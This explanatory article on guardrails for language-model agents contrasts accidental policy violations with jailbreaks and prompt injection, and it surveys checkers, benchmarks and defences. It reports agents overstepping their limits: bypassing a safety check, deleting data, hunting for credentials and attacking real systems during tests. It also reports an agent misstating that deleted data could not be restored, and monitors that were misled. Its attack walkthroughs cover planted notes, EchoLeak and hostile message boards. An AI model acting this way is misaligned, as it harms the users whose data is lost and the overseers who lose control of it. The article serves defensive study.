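# Accidental rule-breaking and adversarial attacks: guardrails for language-model agents

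## Agents, their rules, and two ways the rules get broken

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by using tools over several steps. The tools may run commands, fetch web pages, or read and change database records. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do office work. The people who deploy an agent normally give it a policy, a set of rules it must follow. A guardrail is any mechanism, inside or outside the model, for keeping the agent's actions within that policy.

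An agent can break its rules by making a mistake while trying to do what its user wants, or because someone designed an input to make it fail. Both can produce exactly the same command, so a guardrail that sees only the action may be unable to tell them apart. The two differ over time, because honest errors keep occurring in roughly the same proportions, while an attacker who finds an input that works will use it again.

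### The loop, and where a guardrail can sit

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person. In the post's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

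The model only reads and writes text. On each turn, the software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies the policy, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model replies with either a message to the user or a proposed tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and starts the next turn. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term for everything through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.

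The model proposes each action and the harness executes it, so something else can always intervene before it runs. The operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a database record all reach the model in the same stream of text.

A guardrail can sit at five points around the loop:

- In the model, through its training and through the policy written into its prompt. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing over assuming.
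- On the inputs. A program scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions before the model reads them.
- On the plan, before the agent does anything. A person can review the intended steps, or a program can test them against formal rules, as He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, arranged.
- On each action. A checker, which may be an ordinary program or a second model, examines a proposed call and decides whether it may run.
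- In the permissions of the tools. A user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation, and an agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone.

The oldest way to check an agent's actions is to ask a person to approve them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and many stop paying close attention over time. That inattention is much of the reason developers want automatic checkers, and why it matters what those checkers can withstand.

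### An airline agent with one rule to keep

The example used throughout comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates customer-service desks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has to satisfy the customer's request without breaking company rules. The airline desk's database has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that change the database and seven that do not.

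Under the airline's cancellation policy in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, the agent may not cancel a trip if the passengers have already flown any part of it. It must instead transfer the customer to a human colleague. If nobody has flown yet, the agent may cancel when at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason.

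The policy then warns that the cancellation tool does not enforce any of this, so the tool will cancel any reservation the agent names. By contrast, the system Yao and colleagues set up returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The payment rule therefore has a guardrail in the tool, while the cancellation rule exists only in the model's prompt.

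He and colleagues rewrote the first part of the cancellation rule as a specification, a form that a program can check against the agent's trace (the running record of its calls, their arguments and their results). In slightly simplified notation:

∀ *c* ∈ Cancel, ∃ *c′* ∈ CheckNotFlown: *c′* comes before *c*, *c′* and *c* name the same reservation, and *c′* returned "true".

The formula allows a cancellation only if an earlier check on the same booking passed. A check on a different booking doesn't count, nor does a failed check that the agent ignored.

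Suppose the agent cancels a trip without a valid check. In the first case, it looks up the reservation, sees that the customer booked yesterday, and cancels without doing the check. In the second, the customer falsely claims that a supervisor has already approved the cancellation, and the agent goes along with it. In the third, somebody has planted a note in the reservation record that marks the check as done, and the agent reads the note and cancels. The specification flags all three traces because each has a cancellation without a valid check.

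In the second version, a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break the rules of its developer or operator. In the third, a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, to make the agent serve someone other than its user. Untrusted content is text that an attacker could have written, such as a web page, an email or a tool result.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested similar attacks on 24 airline tasks in which the right response is to refuse. Without an attack, an agent running on GPT 5.4, with the policy in its prompt and no external checker, handled 18 of the 24 tasks correctly in all four trials. It also handled 18 correctly when given false claims of supervisor approval, and 16 when a "pre-approved" note was inserted into tool results. A difference of two tasks is too small to support a ranking of the attacks. The result without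 an attack is probably more striking, because the agent was unreliable on a quarter of the tasks.

### What selects the failure

A slip is a rule violation by an agent that is trying to do what it was asked, with no attacker involved. An attack is an input designed to make the agent or its guardrail fail. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the failure arose by chance during ordinary tasks or because someone was looking for one.

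A faulty plan in the *Soteria* paper illustrates the difference. The plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if 24 or fewer have passed, but otherwise refuses. It never checks whether the passengers have flown. This would seldom do harm among ordinary customers, because few people book a trip, fly part of it and ask to cancel, all within a day. An airline that measured the plan's error rate on last month's requests might find it negligible. But a customer who wants a free flight can deliberately exploit the same flaw every time.

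Security engineers have distinguished accidental faults from deliberate attacks for decades. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish who is who. Although these protocols often consist of only two to five messages, researchers took twelve years to find a serious flaw in one well-known protocol and seventeen to find one in another, which Needham had helped to design. Anderson and Needham explained that a network controlled by an opponent behaves like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They called it Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, the everyday machine on which things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, drew the same contrast between reliable software, which has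 to survive random faults, and secure software, which has to survive an intelligent adversary who repeatedly causes faults on purpose.

One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows why testing a system for accidental failures reveals little about how well it resists attacks. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal used this flaw to draw money from other people's accounts. Ordinary use might never have exposed it, because honest customers do not rewrite their cards.

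Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help with Murphy's, and sometimes they do. A cancellation tool that refused to cancel partly flown trips would stop both a forgetful agent and a deceived one. But a defence against attackers doesn't always prevent accidents. A scanner that looks for planted instructions won't catch a forgotten check, because there is no planted text to find. A language-model agent needs both kinds of protection because it is an unreliable component that reads material from people who may be hostile.

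Many customer service cases fall between a slip and an attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an airline customer who booked by accident, which is not an accepted reason for cancelling, and who then tries calling it a change of plans. Another wants to cancel because of a social event and keeps pressing for an exception. Neither is a hacker, but by the selection test both have begun to search, because they vary or repeat their input after a refusal. It seems reasonable to treat them as weak attackers with little patience and no special knowledge. The right response is the same as for an honest customer, which is to check the reservation. A business-class ticket or a purchase within the past 24 hours still makes the booking eligible for cancellation, while insistence does not.

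### Four causes of a dangerous action

In its account of Claude Code's automatic checker, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have approved, for instance by using a credential it came across or deleting something in its way. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a safety check blocked a software deployment and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The second is the honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect and takes a shared resource for a disposable test copy. Both are accidental, but overeager behaviour deserves more suspicion than its name suggests, because an agent that looks for ways around obstacles may also look for ways around guardrails.

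Prompt injection comes third and is plainly an attack.

The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it had not seen this in practice when it wrote the account, with a checker running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is not an attack in the usual sense, because no outsider has engineered an input, nor is it a slip, because the agent is not trying to do what it was asked. Which one it resembles depends on whether the model takes the guardrail into account. If it does not, its violations will turn up in ordinary testing much as slips do. If it chooses its actions according to what the checker will miss, it is acting as an adversary and may know the system better than any outsider.

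Anthropic holds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Blocking is the right response, but the checker must first recognise the action as bad, and how hard that is depends on who chose the action. Anthropic says it tuned its own checker to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the causes it had examples of from internal testing.

The list doesn't include dishonest users. That omission makes sense for a coding assistant, but for the airline it would leave out the customer who made up a supervisor.

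### Threat models, and who counts as trusted

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, who might try to defeat it, what those people can see and change, and which parties the designer trusts. In Anderson and Needham's model, Alice wants to communicate with Bob over a network that belongs to Charlie, who is not trusted. Sam, who is trusted, helps them. Much of Anderson and Needham's practical advice is to write such assumptions out.

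In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) describes a guardrail that tests an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. It checks that the syntax is valid, the program exists and the program accepts the options given. In a set of 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Althoubi states that the threat model is a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one, and that an agent that games the check needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what any command can reach. The 95.8% covers only invalid commands, so it doesn't include well-formed commands that delete the wrong files.

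For agents, the user is the entry in the threat model that varies most. A coding assistant works for the person at the keyboard. If that person clearly asks it to delete a branch of the code, the request authorises the deletion, and the danger comes from files, web pages and the agent's own initiative. A customer-service agent works for the operator, the company that deployed it. The customer may say which booking to cancel but cannot waive the rule about flown trips, and a customer's claim that someone else has waived it does not prove that they have.

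The two arrangements produce nearly opposite checkers. Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages but not tool results, because hostile text gets in through tool results. The checker that Kang and colleagues built for the airline reads both, and one version of its instructions tells it to accept only facts that tool results confirm, never the customer's claims alone. If the two checkers were swapped, each would rely on the wrong source. Even in the airline setting, the instruction protects against the false supervisor but not against the planted note, which arrives inside a tool result. Whether a reservation record can be trusted depends on who can write in it. If customers can fill in a remarks field, that part of the record is untrusted content, however secure the database is.

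Model developers build a version of this ranking into their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which each instruction has an authority level and the higher level prevails when two conflict. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, after the October 2026 revision, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The airline ranks as a developer and its customer as a user. A coding assistant's user has the same formal rank as the airline's customer, but the developer typically leaves that user far more to decide.

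Delegation can also lead an agent to trust instructions that the user never gave. Coding agents often delegate part of a job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be. Everything then looks to the second agent as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs its check when the first agent delegates, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user requested.

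## How agents break rules when nobody is attacking them

Most of the evidence about accidental rule-breaking comes from customer-service benchmarks, where researchers can run the same request many times, and from incident reports by companies and users whose agents damaged something. Agents in the benchmarks typically leave out a step, while those in the incident reports more often did something nobody had asked for. A check that catches one kind of error may miss the other.

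### Skipped checks and hidden facts

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks to cancel a reservation, gives the reservation number and says they booked it that morning, which would satisfy the 24-hour rule. In several runs, the agent accepted the customer's date and cancelled without looking up the reservation. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is exactly as the policy requires, and a benchmark that examines only that database counts the run as a success. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss because the agent skipped a required check and got the right result by luck.

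The second example is a clinic's appointment assistant. A customer gives an ID number, claims to be a Gold member and asks to book a visit, and almost every agent calculates the price without checking the membership. The agent probably treats a statement in the conversation as an established fact and so doesn't look it up.

Sometimes an agent cannot see the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send someone everything in a folder. Whether the agent may do so depends on who the recipient is, where the documents came from and what they are for. The user may be authorised to use the tool, and the request looks ordinary. In tests, current models sometimes held back, sometimes committed the violation and sometimes failed on requests that the policy permitted. A more careful model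 would help only a little, because the check has to run somewhere with access to the organisation's records.

### Wrong targets and unrequested actions

Several incidents in Anthropic's internal log began with a vague request to the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job whose name looked most similar and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. Another user asked it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

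In other cases the agent knew what it was acting on and went too far. It uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. It also attempted migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a live production database. On another occasion it got a login error and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials.

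Guessing wrong and overstepping can overlap. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to a misinterpreted instruction but still classes it as overeager, along with the token and migration incidents. The distinction matters somewhat for a guardrail, because a program can catch a wrong guess by comparing the job being deleted with the job the user named, if the user named one. To catch overstepping, a checker has to work out what the user authorised, which most users never spell out.

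Agents sometimes break rules that users have stated explicitly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database after he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. This separation restricts what the agent's tools can reach, so protecting production data no longer depends only on the agent following instructions.

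### Rules that drop out of a long session

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows the limit, the harness typically replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit an instruction that the user gave only once, near the beginning.

Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. She had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

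Short tests won't reveal this kind of mistake, because the agent follows the rule as long as the rule is in its context. To prevent this, the harness can repeat the rule on every turn, or store it separately and have a checker apply it to each action.

### Actions that go wrong without an error

When a command fails, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else. An action that succeeds in the wrong place is more dangerous. Althoubi calls this a silent failure and measured it on 640 edits to 224 Python files.

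An agent might read a file and decide to replace lines 40 to 52. If something inserts a line near the top of the file before the edit runs, the edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the editing tool still reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused edits by line number to corrupt 99.1% of files without any error. This shows how fragile editing by line number is, but a result near 100% is almost inevitable once the lines have shifted, and the figure doesn't measure how often files change while an agent is working.

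Edits that named a function to replace changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in an unchanged file, because two functions shared a name. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never changed the wrong place. If the quoted code had changed, the tool found no match and returned an error. The tool also rejected edits when it found several matches. When Althoubi let it use the first match instead, about 2% of exact edits went wrong without an error. Looser matching, which accepts code that merely resembles the quotation, misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with more than one part.

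### How often slips occur

Researchers usually report reliability on τ²-bench as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. Kang and colleagues ran three agents on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, four times each, with the policy in the prompt and no external checker. GPT 5.4 succeeded all four times on 46% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72%.

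The agents were much better at refusing than at acting. Of the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, Sonnet 4.6 was reliable on 23. Of the 26 that require a change to the database, it was reliable on 13, Gemini on six and GPT 5.4 on five. The database tasks require the agent to look things up, offer options and get consent in the right order, so it has more steps to miss.

Results also vary widely between policies. GPT 5.4 was reliable on 60% of the benchmark's retail tasks but only 19% of its telecom tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that telecom customers must perform some of the required actions themselves, using tools the agent cannot call, which makes the order of the steps more important. GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, and later models may well do better.

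Pass^k is an imperfect measure of rule-breaking because it counts failures of every kind. Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that policy violations make up only about a quarter of failures on the airline tasks. Pass^k also counts near-misses as successes.

To find the near-misses, Rabinovich and colleagues used guard code, short programs that each check a proposed action against one policy rule. A guard for the 24-hour rule, for example, looks up the reservation to get its date. Their method replays each guard against a finished conversation and checks whether the agent had already made each lookup the guard needs, or another that would have returned the same information. If it hadn't, the agent acted without knowing whether the rule allowed the action. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the method matched every label.

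Six models were run 200 times each. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations but the highest rate of near-misses, and the two rates had no clear relationship across the models. An agent with few recorded violations may therefore be careful, or its customers may just have told the truth.

Agents most often failed to confirm a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. Some of these near-misses may be partly due to the test's design, since the original benchmark had no dedicated tool for this check and Rabinovich and colleagues had to add one, though a flight search would also have met the requirement. The payment cases seem more troubling. When changing a flight, agents relied on the payment method recorded in the old reservation without checking that it was still valid.

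For tasks that require a database change, Kang and colleagues counted near-misses per action instead of per run. Without a checker, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a lookup before 14.7% of its database changes, Gemini before 18.5%, and GPT 5.4 before 33.8%.

Comparable rates for coding agents are hard to find. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions on which to test its action checker, because for each one an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person had to notice and label it. A collection like that can show what the slips look like, but not how many sessions contain one.

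### Checks that assume an honest agent

An agent that breaks a rule by accident isn't trying to hide it, so a simple check can be worth having even if it would be easy to evade. Althoubi's verifier for shell commands is a good example because its errors are easy to trace. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones.

The verifier checks a command's syntax with the shell's own parser, which reads the command without running it. It then looks for the program on the machine and compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text and manual.

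The 9,930 test commands cover 482 tools. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a collection of examples written by people. The rest are four groups of 1,986 invalid commands, which contain malformed syntax, a program that doesn't exist, a made-up long option (a word after two dashes) or a made-up short one.

The syntax and program checks caught every error in the first two groups and rejected no valid command, because they test the property that makes such a command invalid. Althoubi reports that these two checks catch half of all errors, but this is because those errors made up two of the test's four equal groups. The checks would help less with an agent that seldom misspells a program's name but often invents options.

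The options check caught 91.6% of the made-up options. It also caused all 198 false positives, in which the option was real but the verifier had failed to extract it from the help text. Althoubi reduced the false-positive rate to 7.0% by having the verifier withhold judgement on one ambiguous form of option. This change could not have reduced detection in this test, because none of the invalid commands used that form.

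Althoubi recommends blocking a command if it fails either of the two exact checks, and only issuing a warning if it fails the options check. Once the verifier has stored a tool's options, a check takes about 2.5 milliseconds and doesn't call a model, so there is little reason to leave it out.

The study assumed that the agent isn't malicious, and it relied on artificial errors. Its only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits from a Claude model, all valid, so the detection rate for mistakes that agents actually make remains unknown.

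Althoubi built a code-editing tool that refuses an edit unless it finds one clear match for the quoted code. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. When files had changed, it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for loose matching. The lower rate is reasonable if an agent whose edit is refused reads the file again and submits a better one, as a cooperative agent should.

### Telling the agent what to fix

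A guardrail can be more useful to a cooperative agent if it explains why it blocked an action. ToolGuard, the system behind the guard code in the near-miss study, does this. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) use a language model to match each rule in the airline's policy to the tools it governs and to write examples of requests that comply with or violate the rule. The model turns the examples into tests, then writes and repairs guard code until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts. During a conversation, the guard runs just before the tool. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and returns an explanation, and the agent revises its plan.

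On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the guards raised success on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks on which all ten attempts succeeded from 22.7% to 50.0%. Zwerdling and colleagues also tried showing the agent the policy again before each action, which raised the ten-attempt figure only to 27.3%. The guards' gain therefore seems to come more from blocking actions than from reminding the agent of the policy.

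How well the guards work depends on how accurately the policy is translated into code. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of a set of hand-written tests when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. ToolGuard also can't catch omissions. If the policy entitles a customer to a cancellation and the agent fails to make it, there is no tool call for a guard to check.

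The result did not carry over well to newer models. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks and found that it raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 from 46% to 52% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48% to 44% and Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%. The guards blocked more than 70% of attempted changes to the database. Sonnet reliably handled only five of the tasks that required a change, down from 13. Kang and colleagues blame this on guards that check a call's arguments but not the conversation, and on error messages too generic to show what was missing. Their own checker, a second model that reads the conversation and names the missing step, improved all three agents.

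ToolGuard also increased the rate of near-misses, from 14.7% to 35.5% of changes for Sonnet. Kang and colleagues think that when the guard blocked a call, agents changed the arguments and retried until it let the call through, without doing the lookup they had skipped. If that's right, even an agent that isn't trying to break rules can end up searching for a way past a check.

A more specific message leaves less room for this. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a harness for voice assistants in cars that gives the agent the exact calls it still owes. One rule in their setting requires the assistant, when it switches on the air conditioning, to close any window that is more than 20% open. Suppose the windows stand at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, and the agent proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The harness then:

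1. takes the latest reading of the windows and works out what state the car would be in after the proposed action;
2. finds the windows that would break the rule, here the driver's and the front passenger's;
3. removes any closing actions that the agent has already taken or proposed;
4. returns the two missing calls, ready to run, with the readings that justify them.

The agent only has to copy the correction into its next draft. The harness checks that draft too, because a revision can introduce a new mistake. Other checks require that any identifier in a call has appeared in an earlier tool result, and that the agent has done what it tells the driver it has done.

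Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, running on Claude Opus 4.8, in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. At least one attempt succeeded on 80.0% of tasks (pass@3), against 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. All three succeeded on 53.3%, against 50.0%, a difference of one task. The corrections seem to help some attempts succeed without making the agent consistent, because the model drafts something different each time and the harness can't correct it where no compiled rule applies. The system did best where a program could look up the answer and worst where the agent had to judge whether to ask the driver a question. It was also slow for an in-car assistant, taking 19.2 seconds per turn against the baseline's 3.2.

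### When the agent keeps pushing

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Nobody had attacked the models, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond solving the exercise. By those measures the incidents are slips, though borderline ones.

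Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly stated in their reasoning that the environment was simulated. In its September assessment, it withdrew that interpretation and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, in which a model was willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

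When Anthropic reran parts of the sessions with altered evidence, the models differed in what stopped them. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. As the evidence that its surroundings were real became stronger, Claude Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

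In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what those rates imply for real settings and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Models can also exceed their limits without a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which internet access was switched on deliberately. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

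This persistence matters because many guardrails rely on the agent's cooperation. Althoubi's warnings work only if the agent heeds them. ToolGuard's explanations and the in-car harness's corrections rely on a blocked agent to comply once it knows how. An agent that keeps trying to finish its task, even without being hostile to the guardrail, can use the same explanation to decide what to change before its next attempt. The guardrail then has to handle a series of varied attempts rather than one accidental violation.

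Checks that trust the agent's own account have a related weakness. Anthropic tested whether a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have detected the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. The model may have misled them without trying to deceive anyone.

Claude Code's automatic checker partly accounts for agents that keep trying after a block. When it blocks an action, it returns the reason and instructs the agent to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. This relies on the agent's cooperation, but there is also a fixed limit that applies whatever the agent's reason for trying again. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

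## How engineered inputs subvert an agent

A limit on retries makes sense when the agent itself finds a way past a guardrail by trial and error. An attacker can do the trial and error in advance and give the agent only an input that works. Attackers can do this because a language model decides what to do by reading text, and they can often write some of that text.

### One stream of text

Everything the harness gives the airline agent on a turn reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and it builds its tool call one token at a time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, who are not the group behind *Soteria*, express the choice of an action roughly like this:

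*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, *s* is the operator's instructions, *u* is the user's task, the *a* terms are the agent's actions, and the *o* terms are the tool results. The model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on everything to the right of the bar. An attacker who can add text to a web page or a reservation record controls part of an *o* term, and nothing in the expression limits how much that term can change the action.

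The harness labels the parts of the model's input, for instance with markers that show where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins, but these markers are tokens like the rest of the input. If a model gives more weight to the operator's instructions than to text from a web page, it learned to do so in training, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a database attack that security engineers already know. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests the same remedy will work.

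Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website looks up customers by pasting a visitor's text into a query, the database may run any SQL in that text. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text as a value even if the text is valid SQL.

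A language model has no equivalent of that blank. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model has to read the CV to score it, and the hidden sentence affects the prediction of the next token just as the rest of the CV does. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they can only make it less likely and limit the damage.

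His argument is about guarantees, so it is compatible with the fact that models have become much harder to fool. A low failure rate does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its legitimate privileges on their behalf. The airline agent, for example, has permission to cancel bookings. If an attacker plants a note that gets the agent to cancel a partly flown trip, the cancellation tool receives a valid request from an authorised agent, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into an account.

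Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because the model would have to make that check by reading the same text that confused it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. If the operator can't tolerate that risk, the job may not suit a language model.

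He also passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a remarks field that customers can fill in, the airline agent could do only what a customer may do. The rule is attractive, but it can make an agent much less useful. An email assistant, for example, would lose the power to send email as soon as it read a message from a stranger.

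EchoLeak, a vulnerability that became public in 2025, affected a similar assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, an attacker could use the flaw to extract data without any action by the victim. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email alongside confidential documents, and instructions in the email could make it put some of that material into an answer that leaked it to an outside server.

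Copilot loaded outside mail and internal documents into the same context, so the boundary between them failed. The boundary around its output also failed, because displaying an answer could send data out of the company. Strictly enforcing either boundary would have stopped the leak, even if the model had followed every instruction in the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that none had been affected.

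### How hostile text arrives

Email is only one route into an agent's context. What an attacker can gain depends on both the route and the agent's tools.

- **The user.** A customer who manipulates the airline's agent puts the airline's money and other customers' data at risk. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions "direct" prompt injection, though by the definitions used here it is a jailbreak.
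- **Web pages, emails and files.** Almost anyone can write these, and the victim is usually the user, whose accounts and documents the agent can reach. For a coding agent, the files include other people's code repositories.
- **Tool results.** Even the company's own database can return text that a customer typed. This puts at risk the facts on which the agent bases its decisions, such as whether anyone has flown.
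- **Tool descriptions.** The harness tells the model in words what each tool does. When an outside supplier provides the tool, the supplier may write those words too. The model can read them before it calls the tool, and they may influence how it uses its other tools.
- **Stored memory.** Some agents save notes for later sessions. If an agent saves a planted instruction, it may later read the instruction as its own note, with no sign of where it came from. This endangers tasks that have nothing to do with the original attack.
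- **Messages from other agents.** An agent may take instructions from another agent that works for someone else, or that an attacker has already subverted. One compromised agent can then put the permissions of several at risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of the last of these routes. An agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, its successor, found the board in nearly every run but engaged with it in only 27%, and it never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

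### Defences that leave the decision to a model

Several defences are meant to restore the missing distinction between instructions and data by changing what a model reads or how it responds. They are easy to add to an existing agent, but each still depends on a model's judgement.

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, as OpenAI does with the authority levels in its Model Spec, so that a lower-ranked instruction has less effect when it conflicts with a higher one. The model still has to recognise that a piece of text is an instruction and that it conflicts with another. The airline customer who invents a supervisor's approval is making a false claim, not giving an instruction, and ranking instructions can't settle whether the claim is true.

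Another approach is to mark untrusted content. The harness can put delimiters around a tool result, transform its text so that its source is obvious (Spotlighting), or place reminders of the user's task before and after it (Sandwiching). Marking changes the model's input but not its weights. The model can still ignore the marks, and whether it does depends on the rest of its input, including the attack.

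An input classifier is a separate model that reads each tool result before the agent does and labels it clean or suspicious. Unlike marking, it can keep text out of the agent's context. But any text it passes can influence the agent as much as it would without the classifier, and the classifier has learned from a limited set of examples. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

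Developers can also train the agent on examples of attacks, rewarding it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. This again changes the weights. Whether the agent resists an unfamiliar attack depends on how well the model generalises from the attacks it saw in training.

People are slow to come up with attacks, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses its attacks to train other models. In one comparison, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and human testers in 13%. This suggests that a defence that has survived human testers may not have faced a very strong attacker.

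### What happens when the attacker can adapt

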